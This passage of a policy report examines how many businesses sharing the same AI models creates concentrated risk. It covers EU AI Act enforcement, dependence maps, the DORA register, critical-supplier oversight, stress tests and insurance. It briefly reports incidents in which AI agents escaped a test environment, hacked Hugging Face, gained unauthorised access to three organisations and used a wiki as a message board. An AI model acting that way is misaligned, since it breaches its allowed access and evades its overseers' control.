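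Finally, suppose a company trained a model several years ago with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and 40,000 businesses in the EU still use it for routine work. The Act presumes that the model has a high impact because of its reach, but not that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could therefore try to designate it under Annex XIII. The provider could cite Hacker and colleagues' reading of the Act to argue that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot be classified as having systemic risk.

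Designating the older model might still achieve little. Article 55 would require the provider to assess systemic risks, which Article 3(65) limits to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the model's main danger were an ordinary bias repeated across 40,000 businesses, the provider could argue that it had no such risk to assess.

The law therefore most clearly covers a new danger from one advanced model. It may cover the hiring error, its coverage of the older model is uncertain, and it does not cover the pricing vendor.

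### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a change, the Commission usually holds talks in which the company can offer commitments that then become binding.

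The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly those that had not yet been in informal contact with the Office. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Providers of models in the systemic-risk category also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

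The Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. If several hiring vendors, for example, used this last channel to report the same error in one model, the Office could recognise a pattern that no single vendor had seen. This depends on vendors noticing the error and deciding to report it.

Incidents involving AI agents soon drew much of the public's attention. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

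In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests concerned an OpenAI agent that left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

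Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development. If the exclusion takes precedence, a model could do serious damage outside the laboratory before its provider had any duty to assess its risks.

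By early December, the Commission had apparently not fined any company or recalled any model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The known investigations concern hacking and loss of control, two of the Code's four specified risks. None appears to concern an error or bias that many lawful products share.

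## Mapping which businesses depend on which models

An authority investigating an error that many products share first has to find those products. Model providers' customer lists would identify their direct customers, and user counts would show how widely each model is used, but neither would show which clinics or banks would have to stop work if a model failed.

### What a useful map records

A dependence map is a graph whose nodes are models, cloud hosts, vendors and deployers, and whose links show which of them depend on which others. For the supermarket's hiring tool, one link would show which foundation model the vendor built the tool on, and another would show which cloud company hosts that model.

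A map also needs to show when one model was trained on another's outputs. The newer model would keep running if the older one went offline, so an outage would not reveal the connection. But the distillation experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that such models can share weaknesses, and one attack might work on both.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* treats organisations as the nodes, which suits questions about money and power. Questions about failures also require knowing which models each business uses. When a US government order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, the company's other models kept working, so a map showing only which businesses depended on Anthropic would have included many that were unaffected.

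Each link should also record how much work passes through it, how critical that work is and how quickly the customer could replace the supplier. Suppose six banks use the same model to process loan applications, each bank receives 1,000 applications a day, and the model goes offline. Four banks have tested a substitute and switch after one day, but the other two need 60 days. The backlog reaches 124,000 applications, 97% of them at the two slow banks. If one of the slow banks used the model only to draft letters, its staff could write them and keep lending, and the backlog would be 64,000.

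### Ten banks, ten vendors and three models

Suppose ten banks of equal size each buy a credit-scoring tool from a different vendor. Six vendors use model A, three use model B and one uses model C. One cloud company hosts both A and B, and another hosts C. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, measures concentration at each step of the chain.

| Banks grouped by | Shares | Herfindahl index |
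|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Ten of 10% | 0.10 |
| Model | 60%, 30% and 10% | 0.46 |
| Cloud host | 90% and 10% | 0.82 |

A supervisor who asked the ten banks only for their vendors would find no overlap, yet 18 of the 45 possible pairs of banks share a model. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums squared percentage shares, concentration is 1,000 by vendor and 4,600 by model. The Justice Department's threshold for high concentration is 1,800, but it is meant for judging market power, so it is only a rough guide to the risk of joint failure.

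The result also depends on whether the supervisor counts banks or loan applications. Suppose the bank that relies on model C handles half of all applications and the other nine share the rest equally. C has the smallest share of the three models when the supervisor counts banks, at 10%, but its share rises to 50% when the supervisor counts applications. The index by model then falls to 0.39, while the index by vendor rises to 0.28.

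Links between the models can matter too. If C's developer trained it on A's outputs and the two make nearly the same mistakes, a supervisor worried about shared errors could treat them as one model. The index would then be 0.58 with equal banks.

The map should also record each vendor's fallback model. If A failed and all six of its vendors switched to B, nine of the ten banks would depend on B and the index by model would rise to 0.82. Each vendor's plan could be sensible on its own, but B's provider might not have enough computing power to serve all of them at once.

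### Maps built from public information

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at a public map. By 16 March 2023 it documented 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them, including the reliance of Microsoft's Bing search engine on GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that volunteers would maintain the map. With only 70 applications, it covered the companies that make models much better than the businesses that use them.

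Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) later automated the work in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, tracing family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each tree connects a base model to the versions fine-tuned from it. Models in the same family tended to have similar traits, which supports using ancestry as a clue to shared behaviour.

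But Laufer and colleagues also found that model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, tend to get shorter from one generation to the next and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Documentation therefore gets thinner further down the tree, where a hospital or a bank is more likely to find a version adapted to its work. The trees also don't show where the models are used. A model on the site may have no users, or it may run inside a product that millions of people use.

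A developer can also leave out the name of the parent model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to infer which model came from which. Its test families had only seven or nine models each, all descended from small Llama or Qwen models. Real families can be far larger, and a developer who wants to hide a model's origin may alter the model further.

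*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* has the broadest recent map. Its software searched Google for documents about 36 major model providers, month by month from November 2022. A language model extracted the relationships described in more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blogs and other documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without those that appear only once or twice. It covers investments, ownership and partnerships as well as supply relationships, so it can show patterns such as circular investments among companies.

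The mapping omits private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large model providers. This is a serious gap in studying cumulative risk because a clinic that buys transcription software, for example, has little reason to publish the name of the model inside it. Several documents can also describe the same relationship, so the number of mentions is a better measure of publicity than of dependence.

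### What model companies disclose

Model providers could fill some of these gaps by publishing what they know about their customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because 55 of the indicators were new, others were stricter and the group of companies had changed.

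Seven indicators concern who uses a model and what for. They include the five biggest outside products that use it, its five biggest business customers and its five largest government contracts. On average, companies met 29% of these indicators.

| Company | Indicators met, out of seven |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 5 |
| Anthropic, Google, Midjourney | 2 |
| Meta, Mistral, OpenAI | 1 |
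| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, xAI | 0 |

None of the 13 companies published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Even a company with a perfect score would not reveal most of the businesses that depend on its model, since a list of five large customers would not include forty small clinics that also use it.

Companies don't always have this information either. IBM and Writer told the researchers that they lacked data from deployers on how heavily those customers used their models and for what purposes. A provider may see a million requests from one vendor without knowing whether they come from one hospital or 500.

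In the index, seven companies disclosed which other models their own were derived from, while Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not. Six companies had no published protocol for naming and retiring versions, which makes it harder for customers to record exactly which versions they depend on.

Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were more open than the rest, perhaps because business customers take on some of a model's risk and want to know about it. Regulation may not add much openness, since the EU AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers. A regulator that wants to know about developers' customers will probably have to ask for the information directly.

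### The supplier register in EU finance

The legal tool closest to a dependence map is in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for IT services. National authorities collect the registers and pass them to the EU's financial supervisory authorities, which use them to choose suppliers for direct oversight.

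The European Commission set out the register's fields in a regulation of November 2024. They cover much of what a map needs.

| What a map needs | What the register contains |
|---|---|
| Who supplies whom | An identification code for each supplier and, for each subcontractor, the company it supplies |
| Volume | The yearly cost of the contract |
| How critical the service is | Whether it supports a critical or important function, and how far the firm relies on it |
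| How fast the firm could replace it | How hard the supplier is to replace, whether an exit plan exists and whether the firm has identified alternatives |
| AI model and version | No dedicated field |

Cost is a poor measure of volume, because a cheap model could score every loan application at a bank. The fields on replacement are more useful, but firms fill them in themselves, and only for services that support critical or important functions. A bank that has never tried to leave a supplier may overestimate how easily it could.

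For a critical or important function, the firm must list in the register the direct supplier and any subcontractors that effectively underpin the service, however far down the chain they are. For other functions, it only has to list the direct supplier.

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring vendor uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. If the bank considers credit scoring critical and judges that the service depends on Amazon and Anthropic, it should list both companies along with the vendor. If it considers its hiring tool less important, it can list only that tool's vendor, even if the tool uses the same model. In either case, the bank need not name Claude in the register. The Commission's list of 19 types of IT service includes data analysis and several kinds of cloud service, but has no category for AI.

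If the entries were complete, a supervisor could calculate how many of the ten banks in the example depended on each model developer. But if one company had developed both A and B, the supervisor could not tell that a fault in A would affect six banks while the company's collapse would affect nine. Adding a field for the model and its version would solve this, if vendors told the banks what to enter.

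The field would also need frequent updates. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted less than two months before Google redirected requests for it to another model, so a vendor could have adopted and lost it between two yearly collections of the registers.

A register for finance also misses dependencies in other industries. It would not show, for example, which model a bank's electricity company uses. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a failure in an AI system controlling an electricity grid or telecoms network could stop digital payments and trading, and so cause a financial crisis.

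At an October 2025 workshop described in *FIFAI II*, from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, experts warned about "nth party" dependencies, meaning suppliers of suppliers, however far removed. Participants suggested that supervisors use AI to map these dependencies and monitor incidents in real time. Software could connect the records much faster than people can, but someone would still have to supply the missing names. Only 33% of participants chose stronger disclosure requirements as one of the two measures that would most improve resilience to supplier failures.

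### Ingredient lists and surveys

Software companies already use a software bill of materials to list the components of a product. These lists proved useful in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of programs. A company with complete lists could search them for Log4j, while others had to inspect their systems or wait for vendors to tell them whether their products contained it.

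Two common formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and training data. The fields make this information easier to exchange, but the formats don't oblige vendors to fill them in. The lists also have to cover outside services, not just the files inside a product, because software that reaches a model through an API contains no copy of it.

A map of which businesses depend on which models also has to stay current. Gogia, an analyst quoted on longform.social, wants companies to record a model's base, the history of its derivatives, its datasets and where it is hosted, and says they must keep updating this list because AI systems can change without a new purchase. If a vendor switches models under an existing contract, the customer's purchasing department may have nothing to approve, so the list isn't updated.

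From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of many digital products to draw up a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product's software. The list must cover at least the top-level components, so it could leave out the components those depend on, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. The EU's AI Act also requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to explain how the provider used other companies' pre-trained systems. Authorities can request these documents, but nobody has to combine them into a map of which businesses depend on which models.

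Surveys of businesses cover far more firms in much less detail. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks companies whether they use AI. Cecchetti and colleagues cite its finding that more than 25% of companies in Denmark and Sweden did, compared with fewer than 4% in Romania. Such figures show where a general failure of AI would do the most damage, but not which models companies depend on. The figures for Denmark and Sweden would be the same even if every Danish user relied on one model and every Swedish user on another.

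A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority went further by asking UK financial firms to name their suppliers. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all mentions of model providers, while the three most common cloud providers accounted for 73% of all mentions of cloud providers. As in the example of the ten banks, cloud supply was more concentrated than model supply. But the survey counted how often firms named a supplier, not how much they depended on it.

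### Tracing Chinese models through three US companies

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest to map because a business can run them on its own computers without becoming anyone's customer. In a paper on China's open models, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI calls measuring model adoption "inherently hard".

The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees spent seven months investigating how US companies use Chinese open-weight models. In a November 2026 report, they concluded that the models are already widely used but that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

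The committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A supplier register like DORA's could therefore have missed Alibaba, despite Airbnb's heavy use of its models.

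DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on a significant scale, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. It said it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, but that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A list of the 25 families would not show which would be hard to replace.

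Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere disclosed the connection after releasing Composer 2. Before the connection was public, a business that bought Cursor and another product using Moonshot's model could have believed the two tools were independent.

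The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Downloads are a weak measure of dependence because a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of people, while an automated test may download the same model every hour without serving anyone.

Three hand-picked companies can't show how common such dependence is. The committees are mainly worried about Chinese influence and security, and compare the models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. But a model's country of origin doesn't affect how hard it is to trace. A US business that downloads OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, leaves no more of a customer record than one that downloads Qwen.

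*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report whose 12 recommendations include an ingredient list for AI and a standard for recording where models come from. Both would help with cumulative risk if they covered all models. If they only required companies to declare Chinese models, ten banks that all used the same American model would not have to report it.

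### Secrecy, attackers and incomplete maps

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep secret which models they use. A customer who learns that a hiring tool consists mostly of a rented model and a page of instructions may try to build a cheaper version. Contracts can also forbid a company from naming its suppliers or customers.

A detailed public map would also help attackers. In the example of the ten banks, they would learn that one successful attack on model A might work at six banks, and they could see which two of those would take longest to recover. Publishing every bank's greatest weakness would be unwise, even though secrecy gives only partial protection. Outsiders can sometimes find out which model a product uses, as the independent developer did with Composer 2.

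An authority could collect the full details in confidence and publish only summary figures, such as the index of 0.46. It could then tell each bank privately how many others share its model. This would also keep contracts confidential, although in a sector with few firms even a summary figure might reveal who uses what. The authority's copy of the details would be a valuable target for attackers, so it would need strong security.

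A partial map can still be useful. Suppose only six of the ten banks can find out which model their vendor uses, and four name A, one names B and one names C. If the other four banks all use A, the index is 0.66. If each uses a model that no other bank uses, the index is 0.22. The supervisor can't tell where in that range the true figure lies, but even the lowest possible value is more than twice the 0.10 that a list of vendors would give.

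## Supervising the system as well as the single firm

If six of ten banks depend on the same model, a supervisor gains little by asking one of them to be more careful. That bank can arrange a substitute for itself, but the other five would still fail together if the model failed. The supervisor can instead deal with the company that supplies the model, or prepare all the banks for the model's failure.

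### Direct oversight of suppliers

A critical third party is a supplier on which so many regulated firms depend that an authority supervises it directly. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated the first 19 under DORA. The authorities started with the contracts listed in firms' supplier registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds that they also considered how easily firms could replace each supplier.

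The list consists mainly of cloud, data and IT companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP and Bloomberg. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the 19 sell access to foundation models, including Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. But the registers have no field for the model, so a developer whose models reach banks through cloud companies and software vendors may look less important than it is.

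Under DORA, a lead overseer can demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can then order banks to suspend their use of the service, but this would also be disruptive if the banks had no substitute ready.

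In July 2026, the UK Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first critical third parties. They must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. They also submit yearly self-assessments, and from 2027 financial firms will have to report more about their suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

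In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July list includes the largest cloud companies but no specialist AI developer, although the law would allow one. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the MPs that an AI provider could qualify if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

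UK oversight covers only the resilience of the services that these companies provide to financial firms. An outage clearly falls within that scope, but it is much less clear that the regulators could act if a model stayed online and gave six banks the same wrong credit scores.

Oversight won't prevent every outage either. In the FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speaker described how a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the digital bank Revolut, along with services at several other firms. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that the EU's list omits some suppliers that arguably met its criteria. The law firm suggests that authorities could reach some of these suppliers by examining how the designated companies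 manage their subcontractors.

### Rehearsing a shared failure

If the six banks all plan to switch to the same second model, its provider may have the capacity to serve only three of them. Each bank could pass a test of its own plan, but a joint test would reveal the shortage.

The Bank of England already runs similar tests for cyberattacks and other operational disruption. In an earlier cyber stress test, firms supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops, and the Bank analysed the effects on their operations, their finances and confidence in the system.

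A model that gives misleading results would need a different test, because it would keep running. A supervisor could ask the banks to suppose that their shared model had underestimated the risk of property loans for a year, then ask how each would have found out and what it would do with the loans it had already made. If all the banks planned to sell the loans, the test would also show that simultaneous sales could push down their prices.

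The MPs also recommended AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected the accusation, saying that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though this could change quickly. She said the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, says these tests will probably need to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once. The Bank does not appear to have published results from a joint test simulating a shared model failing or giving wrong answers.

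The July report describes three ways that AI able to find and exploit software flaws could affect the financial system. In the worst case, attackers exploit the same weakness at several firms, and suppliers can't help all their customers at the same time. In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but disruption spreads through smaller shared suppliers, including when one shuts down its service as a precaution. Even in the best case, firms have to install so many urgent repairs that some cause outages. They may also come to rely on a handful of AI developers for their defence, which would create another shared dependence.

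Banks seem more confident than their testing justifies. KPMG (2026) surveyed 150 UK banking executives, and 93% believed their bank could keep operating through a large AI disruption. Yet 26% said their bank had never tested for a failure of its AI systems, and 47% said it had done so only once.

The Bank is also studying whether AI traders would herd. In Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements, language models manage portfolios in a simulated market while central banks observe. Breeden wrote that such simulations could be used to test whether giving the agents different objectives would reduce herding. For now, trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for research, coding support and surveillance. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that AI agents could amplify volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial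 AI* (2026).

### What the Financial Stability Board has asked for

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August 2026 its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He asked financial firms and their technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

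Bailey's most immediate concern was cyber risk, according to the FSB (2026), so his letter is mainly about attackers using AI against technology that firms share, and less about firms sharing a faulty model. Some of the preparation would help with both. He also wants firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal" (empty machines), but that would not help a bank whose rebuilt software sent its requests to the same faulty model.

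In June the FSB (2026) consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. They cover governance, model selection and testing, human oversight, and cyber and supplier risk, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB calls them a menu, and each institution decides which to apply.

Better Markets' *Response to Consultation* argues that a document addressed to individual firms can't manage a risk that exists only in the aggregate. The US advocacy group wants supervisors to monitor how concentrated models and trading strategies are across the sector. It cites a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025 that forced about $19.3 billion of liquidations within an hour. The crash is weak evidence about shared AI models, because exchanges automatically close borrowers' positions when their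 collateral runs short, and these closures can set off others without any AI involved.

The financial industry is divided on how far the FSB should go. GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms, supports the practices but doesn't want supervisors to turn them into prescriptive requirements. *Response to Consultation*, by the Cyber Risk Institute, another industry body, agrees with Better Markets that firm-level practices may not be enough. It calls for system-wide oversight of widely used models and suggests that firms keep a list of the components in their AI systems.

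### Capital, liquidity and pauses in trading

In their report for the ESRB's scientific committee, Cecchetti and colleagues propose adjusting the financial system's general safeguards, including by recalibrating capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers and adapting central banks' lending facilities. They also propose labels that disclose the use of AI in financial products, and rules that make AI providers and users bear some of the losses they cause.

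Extra capital could have kept the ten funds in the earlier example from all having to sell after the price fell 2%. Suppose a rule had required each fund to put $25 million of its own money, instead of $20 million, towards its $100 million of bonds. After the same 2% fall, a fund would have $98 million of bonds and $23 million of its own money. Its lenders would let it hold up to five times that amount in bonds, or $115 million, so it would not have to sell. Forced sales would begin only after a fall of more than 6.25%.

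However, the funds must be free to use the extra $5 million in a crisis. If the rule required a four-to-one ratio at all times, the limit after a 2% fall would be $92 million, and every fund would have to sell at once. Extra capital also costs money in calm years, because a fund with $20 million of its own could start with only $80 million of bonds.

Liquidity rules work similarly, by making a fund or bank hold enough cash to meet withdrawals without selling assets. A circuit breaker pauses trading, which lets people check whether a model has misread the news and gives buyers time to appear, but a fund that must repay its lenders will still have to sell when trading resumes.

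A major advantage of these measures over the others is that a supervisor can use them without knowing who depends on which model. Extra capital absorbs losses whether the funds sold because of a shared model, a shared textbook or a rumour, but it does not help a creditworthy applicant whom every bank rejects.

### Auditing many models together

To find shared errors in lending, an authority could send the same applications to every bank's system and record each decision. Suppose it tests the ten lenders from the earlier example with 1,000 applicants who would repay. If the lenders' errors are independent, it should find nobody whom all ten reject. If the lenders make one common decision about a random half of the applicants, it should find about 50 such people.

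Choosing the 1,000 people is harder than running the test. Records of repaid loans include only people approved by at least one lender, so they leave out the applicants whom every lender rejects. The authority would have to write artificial applications, or lenders would have to approve a small random sample of the people they normally turn down. The authority would also have to decide how much of the overlap came from applications that any lender would find difficult, which researchers still disagree about.

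EU banking supervisors already compare models across banks, though for another purpose. Under Article 78 of the Capital Requirements Directive, banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements must run them on common test portfolios at least once a year. Supervisors look mainly for models that underestimate risk compared with the rest. Under the same article, supervisors must not push banks towards preferred methods or cause herd behaviour when they correct a model. An audit for monoculture could use the same procedure to look for models that agree too closely, but no authority appears to have run such an audit on credit or hiring models.

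### Would more vendors help?

Buying from more vendors helps much more with outages than with errors. Suppose two models run on separate cloud hosts and are each offline 1% of the time, independently. A bank that can switch between them would be without a model only 0.01% of the time. Averaging their answers to reduce errors helps less. If their errors have the 0.77 correlation that Spiro measured in forecasting, the variance falls by only 11.5%. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models trade more alike, even across companies, which suggests that the benefit of averaging could shrink as models improve.

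A regulator could go further and limit how many banks may use the same model. Suppose the best credit model wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants and the next best wrongly rejects 8%. Ten banks all use the best model until the regulator makes five of them switch to the next best. The table shows what happens to 1,000 good applicants who each apply to all ten banks.

| | All ten use the better model | Five use the weaker model |
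|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 500 | 650 |
| People whom every bank rejects, if the two models' errors are independent | 50 | 4 |
| People whom every bank rejects, if the weaker model repeats all the better one's errors | 50 | 50 |

If the models' errors are independent, the rule causes 150 more rejections but lets 46 people get a loan who would otherwise have had none. If the errors overlap, the rule makes the banks less accurate with no benefit. A regulator therefore needs an audit of the models' joint errors before imposing such a rule, because the models' brands are a poor guide to whether their errors overlap.

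Running several models also means having more systems to defend. If a bank sends customer data to two systems and each has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is almost 4%. The chance that both fail is 0.04%, so the second system makes data theft more likely but a complete loss of service less likely. Small banks would find defending several systems hardest because they have fewer security staff.

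A milder rule would require each firm to have a tested back-up. The FSB's practices already include planning for continuity and for leaving a supplier. The firm could still use the best model on ordinary days, and the main cost would be repeated testing. Regulators could also require some randomness, for instance by having lenders approve a few borderline applicants by lottery. This would help some people whom every model rejects, and the repaid loans would provide the evidence that an audit lacks. But lenders would lose money on some of these loans, and borderline applicants who lost the lottery would get a poor explanation.

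### Insurers and correlated claims

An insurer also has reason to ask which model each customer uses, because customers that share a model may all make claims in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim caused by AI, so it expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, an insurer with $50 million in reserve will almost never run out. If all 1,000 businesses depend on one model that either works or fails for everyone, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion, which is 20 times its reserve.

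An insurer that charged customers more for relying on a widely used model would put a price on shared dependence, which reviewers of single products don't do. But it would see only its own customers, and it could refuse to cover the risk instead. In 2022, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies because the losses could exceed what the market could absorb. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers may want these exclusions for reasons other than correlated losses, such as uncertainty about who is liable, but an insurer that excludes AI claims no longer needs to find out which model its customers share.

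### Authorities outside finance

Authorities have some comparable powers over energy, telecoms and health care, mostly for cybersecurity. The EU's NIS 2 directive allows joint European assessments of critical supply chains in these sectors. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. The Bank of England expects the bill to make energy and telecoms more resilient if the government implements it well. Like the rules for finance, these powers are better suited to dealing with attacks and outages than with wrong answers from AI systems.

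Aviation regulators have the clearest power over a fault shared by many firms. They can order every airline that flies a type of aircraft to repair the same part, or ground the whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Employment regulation has no equivalent. Labour authorities can investigate an employer or a vendor for discrimination, but none appears to designate hiring vendors as critical or test several vendors' tools together.
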